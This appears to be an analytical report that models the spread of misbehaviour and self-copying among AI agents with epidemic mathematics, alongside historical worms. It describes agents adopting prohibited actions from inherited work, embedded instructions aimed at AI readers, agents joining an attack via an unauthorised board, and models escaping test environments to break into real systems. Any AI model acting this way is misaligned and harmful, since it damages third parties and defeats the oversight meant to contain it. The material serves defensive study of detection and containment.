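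How long uneven spreading affects an outbreak depends on its cause. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that people who spread a disease because they have many contacts also tend to catch it early, so the outbreak slows once few of them are left to infect. People who are biologically more infectious are not necessarily more exposed, and can keep driving an outbreak throughout. The agents resemble the people with many contacts. Each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read agent in its run. Among agents with at least five turns, well-connected ones were about as likely to end up infected (93%) as the others (92%).

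Some documents kept spreading infections without further action from the assistant that wrote them. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single document infected 14 agents over 41 steps, and those agents and their descendants made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. Resetting the assistant that wrote the document would not have removed it. In another run, the infections descended from one seed paused for 23 steps and then reached five more agents. During the pause, an observer could easily have declared that line extinct.

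### Mutation, contagion and recovery

Wu and colleagues break the process into parts and measure some of them separately. Their model has susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered states. An exposed session has received material from a session that went wrong but has not yet acted on it or passed it on. They use "accidental mutation" to mean a session going wrong without a bad example to follow. For contagion to occur, a session must receive the material and adopt the unsafe course. Recovery includes both self-correction and outside intervention.

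Wu and colleagues tested adoption by having models take over another agent's unfinished work just before a prohibited action. They also ran each of the 20 simulated workplace tasks in a legitimate version and with a direct request for the prohibited action. The last column of the table adds the number of hand-offs per infected session at which R0 would equal 1, assuming that a session passes the problem on if and only if it carries out the action.

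| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited work | Hand-offs needed for R0 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 1.2 |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 1.8 |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 2.5 |

Every model was more likely, by 5 to 45 percentage points, to carry out the prohibited action when it inherited the work than when somebody directly asked it to. A model's record of refusing bad requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist infection. For Qwen3.8-27B, only three of the 20 tasks showed a difference, and one of those showed the opposite effect.

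The experiment provides much less evidence about mutation. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of one in a million or one as high as 14%. The bad examples were also artificial, all written by a modified model with weakened refusals, and Wu and colleagues don't know how closely they resemble what agents would pass on by themselves.

Recovery was not measured, and it would be easy to overestimate. In another test, deepseek-v4-flash received only part of the earlier agent's work and carried out no prohibited actions in 60 trials, but it also completed no tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved. Counting only harmful actions would have misclassified all 60 trials as recoveries.

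Wu and colleagues examined contact in 14 set-ups that developers use to test agents in parallel. In one, two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a shared default network. In another, separate networks blocked the same kind of transfer. The researchers supplied the address themselves and used no language model, so the test shows that a path existed but does not show that an agent would find it.

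Wu and colleagues write down a threshold but don't estimate it, because that would take contact and recovery rates from a monitored population.

*Mind Viruses* followed infections for up to ten hops and found that their content mutated. Agents retold the idea in their own words, often making it milder. The infection rate didn't fall as the idea changed, and some altered versions spread as well as before.

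The experiment measured the chance of infection per meeting, p, at each hop. Each generation had a fixed number of meetings, divided among the agents infected in the previous one, because simulating every meeting would have become unmanageable as infections multiplied. The results therefore don't give a reproduction number, which also depends on how many others each infected agent meets. The infection rates were also sensitive to the agents' instructions, and adding a short warning made the agents almost immune.

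### Does one exposure suffice?

All these reproduction numbers are based on the assumption that a single contact can pass the infection on. By contrast, *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) describes "complex contagions", which are risky, costly or novel behaviours that people adopt only after seeing several others do so.

If agents behaved this way, R0 would be the wrong test. Suppose that an agent needs two infected contacts at about the same time. The SIS equation then becomes, roughly,

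dx/dt = βx²(1 − x) − γx.

When x is tiny, x² is much smaller, so the infection dies out however large β is. One case in an uninfected population infects nobody. But with β = 5γ, an infection that reaches more than 28% of the population grows until it settles at 72%. The starting size determines the outcome, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of agents that work together. A transmission tree would not help, because each case would have several parents.

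In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested two small models by telling an agent that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The probability that the agent would also accept the claim rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of accepting peers increased. A plausible claim needed the support of 3 peers if they were experts and about 9 if they were unreliable.

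In simulated networks of 30 agents, claims near the tipping point reached 67% of agents in clustered networks, where connected agents tended to share neighbours, compared with 43% in random networks with the same number of connections. Clustering normally slows an infection that needs only one contact to spread, because more contacts are with agents already infected, but it helps an infection that needs several. Once all the agents agreed, the belief persisted after Banerjee and Moghaddas removed the permanent believers they had used to establish it.

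The instructions to the agents explain part of this result. By default, each agent's description said it tended to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, which comes close to prescribing a threshold. With other descriptions, agents accepted a claim from a single peer or never accepted it. The claims were also beliefs for agents to hold rather than instructions for them to pass on.

The file-sharing simulation suggests the opposite. Of the 286 infected agents that did not start with a seed, 90% were infected by the first file they read that was known to be infected. Repeated exposure did not always cause infection either, as one GPT-5.6 Luna agent read six infected versions without becoming infected. If each reading had independently had a 69% chance of infecting the agent, the rate measured for that model in the smaller populations, the odds against this would have been more than 1,000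 to 1. The chance of infection evidently varies between agents or files.

Single-contact models therefore seem reasonable for instructions that an agent follows as soon as it reads them, but doubtful for opinions and habits that agents pick up from the majority. For those opinions and habits, an R0 below 1 would not rule out spread.

### From simulations to deployed agents

How far something spreads in a simulated population depends on the contacts the modeler assumes. In Smallville, a 2023 simulation of 25 agents, a party invitation spread by word of mouth to 13 of them. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tried to reproduce this result without data on which agents knew each other. In its model, the invitation reached about 7 agents if each had four acquaintances and about 19 if each had ten.

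In the smaller file-sharing populations, no general measure of the network predicted how far the infection spread. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, populations with similar levels of activity ended with anywhere from none to all of their agents infected. The spread seems to have depended more on which files the seed reached than on the number of connections. An average from a few dozen simulations could therefore be far from the outcome in any one office or company.

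Deployed agents have interacted on a much larger scale. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board in 2026. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody has published a transmission tree that would show whether this was an outbreak. Agents could have reached the board because others told them about it, because their tasks contained the same information, or because each discovered it alone. Only the first of these is contagion, and Wu and colleagues say that the agents' convergence on the board isn't enough to distinguish between the three explanations.

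*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on the forum Moltbook for a month and found that early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, though agents usually disengaged instead of escalating. A contentious topic could produce some of this pattern even if no agent influenced another. People may also have been behind some of the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that a security breach at the forum cast doubt on every claim of autonomous behaviour there.

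There is some evidence of attempted infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that carried instructions aimed at AI readers. These posts could have seeded an infection, but the count doesn't show how many agents read the instructions, followed them or passed them on. The paper also cites a report by OpenAI that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, with no effect observed outside simulated tools.

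## How quickly must infections be found and removed?

An outbreak dies out if each infection causes, on average, fewer than one new infection before defenders remove it. Defenders may notice an infected machine when it tries to infect another, or they may find it later for an unrelated reason, such as a routine check. The deadline for removal is measured in attempts in the first case and in time in the second.

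### Detection per attempt

Suppose each attempt leads, with chance d, to the removal of the machine that made it. A copy then makes 1/d attempts on average. Each attempt produces a new infection with probability pv, so

R0 = pv/d.

Spread can sustain itself only if the success rate per attempt, pv, exceeds d. The attempt time T does not affect R0. An agent that needs a week for each attempt has the same R0 as one that needs an hour, because both run the same risk per attempt.

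At the 33% success rate used in the earlier illustration, if every target is vulnerable, defenders would have to catch the attacking machine in more than 33% of its attempts. If only 1 target in 100 is vulnerable, catching it in about 1 attempt in 300 is enough, because the agent makes about 300 attempts for each success and defenders could notice it during any of them.

This assumes that an attempt can succeed even if it exposes the attacker. If detection always stopped the attempt before it succeeded, the threshold would be pv/(1 + pv), which is 25% for the easy targets and still about 1 in 300 for the scarce ones. The cleaning thresholds derived from *AgentWorm*, between 67% and 81%, have the same form but apply per message cycle instead of per attempt.

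The formula also assumes that defenders who catch a machine do not find the copies it has already made. If they traced half of those copies before the copies made any attempts, R0 would halve, and a detection rate of 17% would be enough for the easy targets.

Attempts are not independent if some owners watch their machines closely and others hardly at all, and this makes spread harder to stop. Suppose defenders catch 60% of the attempts made from half of the infected machines and 6% of those made from the other half. The average is still 33%, but a machine in the neglected half makes about 17 attempts before anyone removes it, and R0 is 3 instead of 1.

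Copies can also disappear for reasons unrelated to their attempts. If that happens after an average time L, R0 is roughly pv/(d + T/L). In the earlier illustration, where attempts took 50 minutes and 1 target in 100 was vulnerable, copies had to be removed within 10.5 days. If 1 attempt in 600 led to the copy's detection, removal within 21 days would be enough.

### Reaction times against a fast worm

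In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues calculated how fast defenders would have had to react to contain Code Red. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm that made 10 infection attempts a second. A defence counted as completely effective if, in 95% of outbreaks, it kept the worm to no more than 1% of those machines for 24 hours. In the idealised version, every machine on the internet took part in the defence and received each alert at the same moment.

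One defence was blacklisting, in which the system identifies infected machines one at a time and the other machines then ignore their traffic. It worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. This limit is the epidemic threshold, at which each copy causes about one new infection before it is blocked. A copy making 10 attempts a second takes 19.9 minutes on average to reach a vulnerable machine.

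Moore and colleagues write that with any longer reaction time the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine. The SIR formula predicts fewer infections, because a blacklisted machine never spreads the worm again. With a reaction time of 30 minutes, R0 is 1.5 and the worm would reach just under 60% of the machines. With two hours, R0 is 6 and it would reach nearly all of them, as it did in the simulations.

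The other defence, content filtering, blocks any traffic that matches a description of the worm. One alert then stops every copy, so the system had two hours to react instead of 20 minutes. This advantage depends on one description fitting all copies.

The 20-minute deadline applies to every infection for as long as the outbreak lasts, while the two-hour deadline applies only once, counted from the first infection. Much of those two hours can pass before anyone notices the outbreak. Sellke and colleagues cite an early-warning system that could detect Code Red once it had infected 0.03% of vulnerable machines, or about 108 of the 360,000. At the simulated rate of spread, the worm would have reached 1% of vulnerable machines about 70 minutes later.

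Defenses must react sooner to faster worms. To keep a worm that made 100 attempts a second from infecting more than 10% of machines, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, filtering had to react within about 2 minutes.

These figures assume that everybody takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage on a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak, with filters that reacted within two hours. With filters on customer networks in 75% of the networks that make up the internet, the worm still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because those providers carry traffic between the others.

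However quickly the 100 best-connected providers reacted, they could not keep a worm that made 100 attempts a second from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable machines. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between those machines. (The paper's text gives 99.7%, which is the share of paths between networks.) If the open paths were spread evenly, each copy would still have infected about 0.3 machines an hour, enough to multiply the number of infections more than a thousandfold in a day.

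Blocking a share c of all paths multiplies R0 by 1 − c, so it ends the spread only if c exceeds 1 − 1/R0. Nobody was removing Code Red infections within hours, so R0 was very high, and blocking any realistic share of paths would not have stopped the worm without removal. Against a slow agent with an R0 of 3, blocking more than two thirds of the paths would be enough.

### Limits on the number of contacts

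Sellke and colleagues turned the threshold into a rule that doesn't require detecting the worm. If a machine may contact at most M new addresses before somebody checks it, and a fraction v of addresses is vulnerable, it infects at most Mv others on average. The worm is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/v. That limit is 11,930 contacts for Code Red and, assuming 120,000 vulnerable machines, 35,791 for Slammer.

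The Code Red limit of 11,930 contacts is equivalent to the 20-minute deadline, because a copy that makes 10 attempts a second reaches it in 19.9 minutes. But a limit on contacts applies at any speed of spread.

In the proposed system, a counter tracks how many distinct addresses each machine contacts over a cycle of weeks or months. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline for a thorough check, and every machine is checked at the end of the cycle. Below the threshold, outbreaks stay small but vary in size. With a limit of 10,000 contacts, a Code Red outbreak starting from ten infected machines would have a 95% probability of infecting no more than 150 machines in total. With a limit of 5,000, it would infect no more than 27.

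Such limits would barely have disturbed ordinary users. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In that time, 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

An agent that chooses its targets better than Code Red did would require a much lower limit. At a 33% success rate, the limit of 1/(pv) is about 300 targets if 1 in 100 is vulnerable, 30 if 1 in 10 is, and 3 if all are. At most 3% of the Berkeley machines would have reached a monthly limit of 300, but a limit of 3 would make a computer useless. Computers today also contact many more addresses than they did in 2005, when the paper appeared.

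The limit could still catch an agent that has to search for its targets. In one case described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and eventually broke into one company's application. That is more than twice as many addresses as the busiest Berkeley machine contacted in a month.

Sellke and colleagues warn that their scheme may have to be deployed everywhere to work best, and they analysed only worms that choose addresses at random. The equivalent of their scheme for message-borne infections is a limit on hand-offs. If each session could hand its work to only one other session, R0 could not exceed the chance of uptake, which is at most 1.

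### What each measure changes

Most defences change one term of R0 = pvL/T. The table shows what happens when defenders improve each term by a factor of two, for an infection that would otherwise cause one new infection a day and last ten days.

| Measure | Term it changes | R0 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 10 | 18 hours |
| Cleaning or shutting down copies twice as fast | L halves | 5 | 21 hours |
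| Patching half of the vulnerable machines | v halves | 5 | 42 hours |
| Hardening machines so that half as many attempts succeed | p halves | 5 | 42 hours |
| Limiting the rate of attempts to half | T doubles | 5 | 42 hours |

All four measures halve R0, but faster cleaning hardly slows the outbreak while R0 is high. The growth rate is pv/T − 1/L, and 1/L is small when infections last a long time. Defenders who judge their progress by the growth curve could therefore conclude that cleaning achieves nothing, even though it brings R0 as close to the threshold as patching half of the machines would.

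None of the four measures in the table stops the spread alone, but their effects multiply, so all four together would bring R0 down to about 0.6.

The effect of a rate limit depends on the other terms. Moore and colleagues estimate that if every machine limited how often it opened connections to new addresses, a worm would spread up to ten times more slowly, but its growth would remain exponential. That is correct if nobody removes the worm, but if removal is already under way, a tenfold increase in T lowers R0 tenfold and may end the outbreak. Sellke and colleagues give the example of a limit of one new contact a second, which would hardly affect an agent that needs 50 minutes for each attempt.

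Sellke and colleagues describe a temporary quarantine scheme by Zou and colleagues that confines every machine that triggers an alarm and releases it after a short time, because many alarms are false. Confinement slows a worm by giving each copy less time to try to spread, but it can't guarantee containment because R0 may still be above 1.

### Why cleaning alone allows reinfection

Cleaning leaves a machine susceptible, as in the SIS model, while patching does not. If a fraction g of all vulnerable machines has been patched, and defenders clean the others without patching them, the endemic level becomes

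x* = 1 − g − 1/R0,

where R0 is the value before any patching. With an R0 of 3, two thirds of the machines are infected if none are patched and one third if a third are patched. The infection dies out once defenders have patched two thirds.

If defenders patch each machine only when they clean it, the outbreak follows the SIR model and ends without further measures, but with an R0 of 3 it infects 94% of the machines before then. Patching two thirds of the machines in advance would have prevented the outbreak.

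Faster cleaning can also end an outbreak if it brings R0 below 1, but defenders have to maintain that pace until the last copy is gone. In Guan and colleagues' network, the infection grew back from a single overlooked agent.

Patching is usually slow. Moore and colleagues report that after Code Red, most machines took sixteen days to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later. Sometimes attacks begin before a patch exists. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) estimates that attackers first used a weakness an average of seven days before its patch came out.

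A single patch also protects fewer machines against an agent that can use several weaknesses than against a worm that relies on one. A machine with two suitable weaknesses remains vulnerable until its owner fixes both, so v falls by less than the share of machines patched.

### Protecting the most connected machines

If an infection spreads through a network of contacts, defenders can achieve more by choosing which machines to protect. In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the SIS model to compare random protection with protecting the hubs first. Here λ is again the infection rate along one connection divided by the removal rate.

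Protecting a random fraction g of nodes has the same effect as reducing λ to λ(1 − g), so the infection dies out once g exceeds 1 − λ_c/λ. In a network where each node has about six connections, λ_c is about 0.16. At λ = 0.25, the formula gives a threshold of 36% of nodes protected, compared with 38.5% in simulations.

In an infinite scale-free network λ_c is zero, so protecting nodes at random would work only if it covered every node. For finite networks with the same mean degree, the thresholds given earlier imply that random protection would have to cover about 71% of 10,000 nodes or 81% of a million. When Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani protected the most connected nodes first, about 16% was enough. Their approximate formula, e^(−2/(mλ)) with a minimum degree m of 3, underestimates this share at this value of λ, giving only 7%.

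The same pattern appeared on a map of 6,313 nodes of the real internet. Protecting a random 25% of them cut the infected share by less than half, while protecting a very small share of the most connected nodes stopped the infection from persisting.

In the earlier example, 1% of nodes have about 242 connections each and the rest have about 3.6. Protecting that 1% raises the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.39, whereas protecting a random 1% of nodes raises it by about 1%.

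Protecting hubs helps less against an agent that can work on only one target at a time. In the same network, 40% of all connections lead to a hub, so protecting the hubs, which are 1% of machines, wastes 40% of the agent's attempts and lowers R0 by 40%. That is a large reduction for so few machines, but an R0 of 3 would fall only to 1.8. In simulations reported in *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity*, protecting the best-connected 0.1% of nodes greatly slowed an infection that could use all of a hub's connections, but barely slowed one in which every infected node had the same capacity to infect. Against an agent that tries random addresses, protecting hubs is no better than protecting any other machines.

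Defenders also need to know which machines are hubs. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, the most effective strategies require a map of the whole network, which defenders rarely have. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), describe a method that doesn't require one. Defenders pick a random node, then pick one of its contacts at random and protect that contact. Nodes with more connections are more likely to be picked as contacts, so this method often finds hubs without counting connections. In the example network, a contact chosen this way is a hub 40% of the time, although hubs make up only 1% of nodes.

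For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues calculated that their method could stop any infection, however easily it spreads, by protecting about 25% of nodes instead of nearly 100%. Stopping a less infectious one requires protecting fewer nodes.

Later methods improved on both approaches. Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), in *Improving immunization strategies*, describe a method that also uses only local information but performs almost as well as protecting the hubs directly. Schneider, Mihaljev and Herrmann (2011), in *Inverse targeting*, rank nodes by how much they help hold the network together. On two real networks, this was up to 33% more efficient than repeatedly protecting the node with the most connections. The operator of an agent platform could apply any of these methods, because the platform's logs record which agents exchange messages.

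### Removing copies one by one or all at once

The models above mostly treat removals as independent, but an action that stops many copies at once can end an outbreak even when R0 is far above 1.

WannaCry stopped this way in 2017. Each copy tried to contact a particular web domain before spreading and did nothing further if the domain responded. A security researcher registered the domain within hours of the outbreak, without knowing that this would halt the worm. But registering it did not change v, and NotPetya used the same weakness in Windows the following month.

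Conficker, a worm that first spread among Windows machines in 2008, had no such switch. In 2009, a group of companies and researchers took control of the domains it used to receive instructions. This made the infected machines useless to whoever had released the worm, but the worm stayed on them. About a million machines still carried it six years later.

Removing every copy takes a long time when copies are removed independently. Even if no new infections occur and every copy has the same chance of removal each day, clearing N copies takes about L × (ln N + 0.58), where L is the average lifetime of a copy. A million copies with an average lifetime of 30 days would take about 14 months to clear. The Conficker worm took much longer because most of the remaining machines were ones nobody looked after.

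Defenders would have far more time to contain a copying agent if one action could stop every copy than if they had to remove copies individually. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 360,000 machines are vulnerable, 1 target in 100 is one of them, and the population doubles every 7.3 days. To stop the spread by individual removals, defenders would have to find each copy within 10.5 days on average. A single action would keep the total below 1% of the vulnerable machines if it came within about 86 days of the first infection. If every target were vulnerable, defenders would have 2.5 hours on average to find each copy, or about 21 hours to take the single action.

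The action has to reach nearly every copy, though. If it stops 9,990 of 10,000 copies and R0 is 3, the chance that all ten remaining copies die out without further action is about 1 in 59,000. Defenders could repeat an incomplete action, but only if they did so before the population recovered. If each action removes 99% of copies, they would have to repeat it at least once every 6.6 doubling times, which is every 48 days in the slower case above and every 12 hours in the faster one.

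Such an action exists for copies that call a hosted model through one account, but probably not for copies that run their own open-weight models. For message-borne infections, the developer of an agent framework could turn on isolation by default. Isolation cut the success rate to zero in *AgentWorm*'s tests.

One incident Anthropic found included a small example of central removal. A model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The registry's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, which ended further downloads. By then, 15 systems had installed and run it, and removing it from the registry did not clean them.

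### How long intrusions go unnoticed

The best evidence on detection times comes from investigations of intrusions by people. In the 2025 cases covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false pretences. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access, the average dwell time was 393 days.

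The table applies these dwell times to the earlier illustration, in which each attempt takes 50 minutes and 33% succeed. It treats each dwell time as the average lifetime of a copy.

| Lifetime of a copy | Attempts | R0 if 1 target in 10 is vulnerable | R0 if 1 in 100 | R0 if 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 29 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 14 days | 403 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 122 days | 3,514 | 116 | 12 | 1.2 |
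| 393 days | 11,318 | 373 | 37 | 3.7 |

If 1 target in 100 is vulnerable, the typical dwell time is just above the threshold, so small changes can determine whether spread sustains itself. The 14-day figure is a median, but R0 depends on the mean. If infections were removed at a constant rate, a median of 14 days would correspond to a mean of 20, and R0 would be 1.9 instead of 1.3.

Dwell times are an imperfect substitute for the lifetime of a copy. They end at detection, but removal comes later. They also describe a whole intrusion, which may involve many machines, and they leave out undetected intrusions. On the other hand, they leave out most of the attacks that security software stops within minutes, because nobody calls in investigators for those. An agent running on an expensive GPU might also attract the GPU owner's attention sooner than a human intruder would.

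Many victims learn of an intrusion from someone else. According to Mandiant, organisations detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, and an outside party alerted them in 34%. In the remaining 14%, the intruders announced themselves, which is common in ransomware cases. A copying agent would have no ransom to demand, so its victims might not get that early warning.

Intrusions by AI models can also go unnoticed for months. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April, about 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic found it. Neither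 of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic reported in September that it had happened in January and was discovered only in August, six to eight months later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

None of these models copied itself, and each run involved a single instance of Claude. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one the model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Thirty-four hours is enough time for about 40 attempts of 50 minutes each. In the illustration, a copying agent that stayed active for 12 weeks, with 1 target in 100 vulnerable, would have an R0 of about 8.

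Anthropic has since tested whether newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions while a model is running would have caught them reliably. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident but caught the other two they were tested on. Both kinds need access to the model's activity. Anthropic has that access for models on its own systems, but no one is guaranteed to have it for an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.
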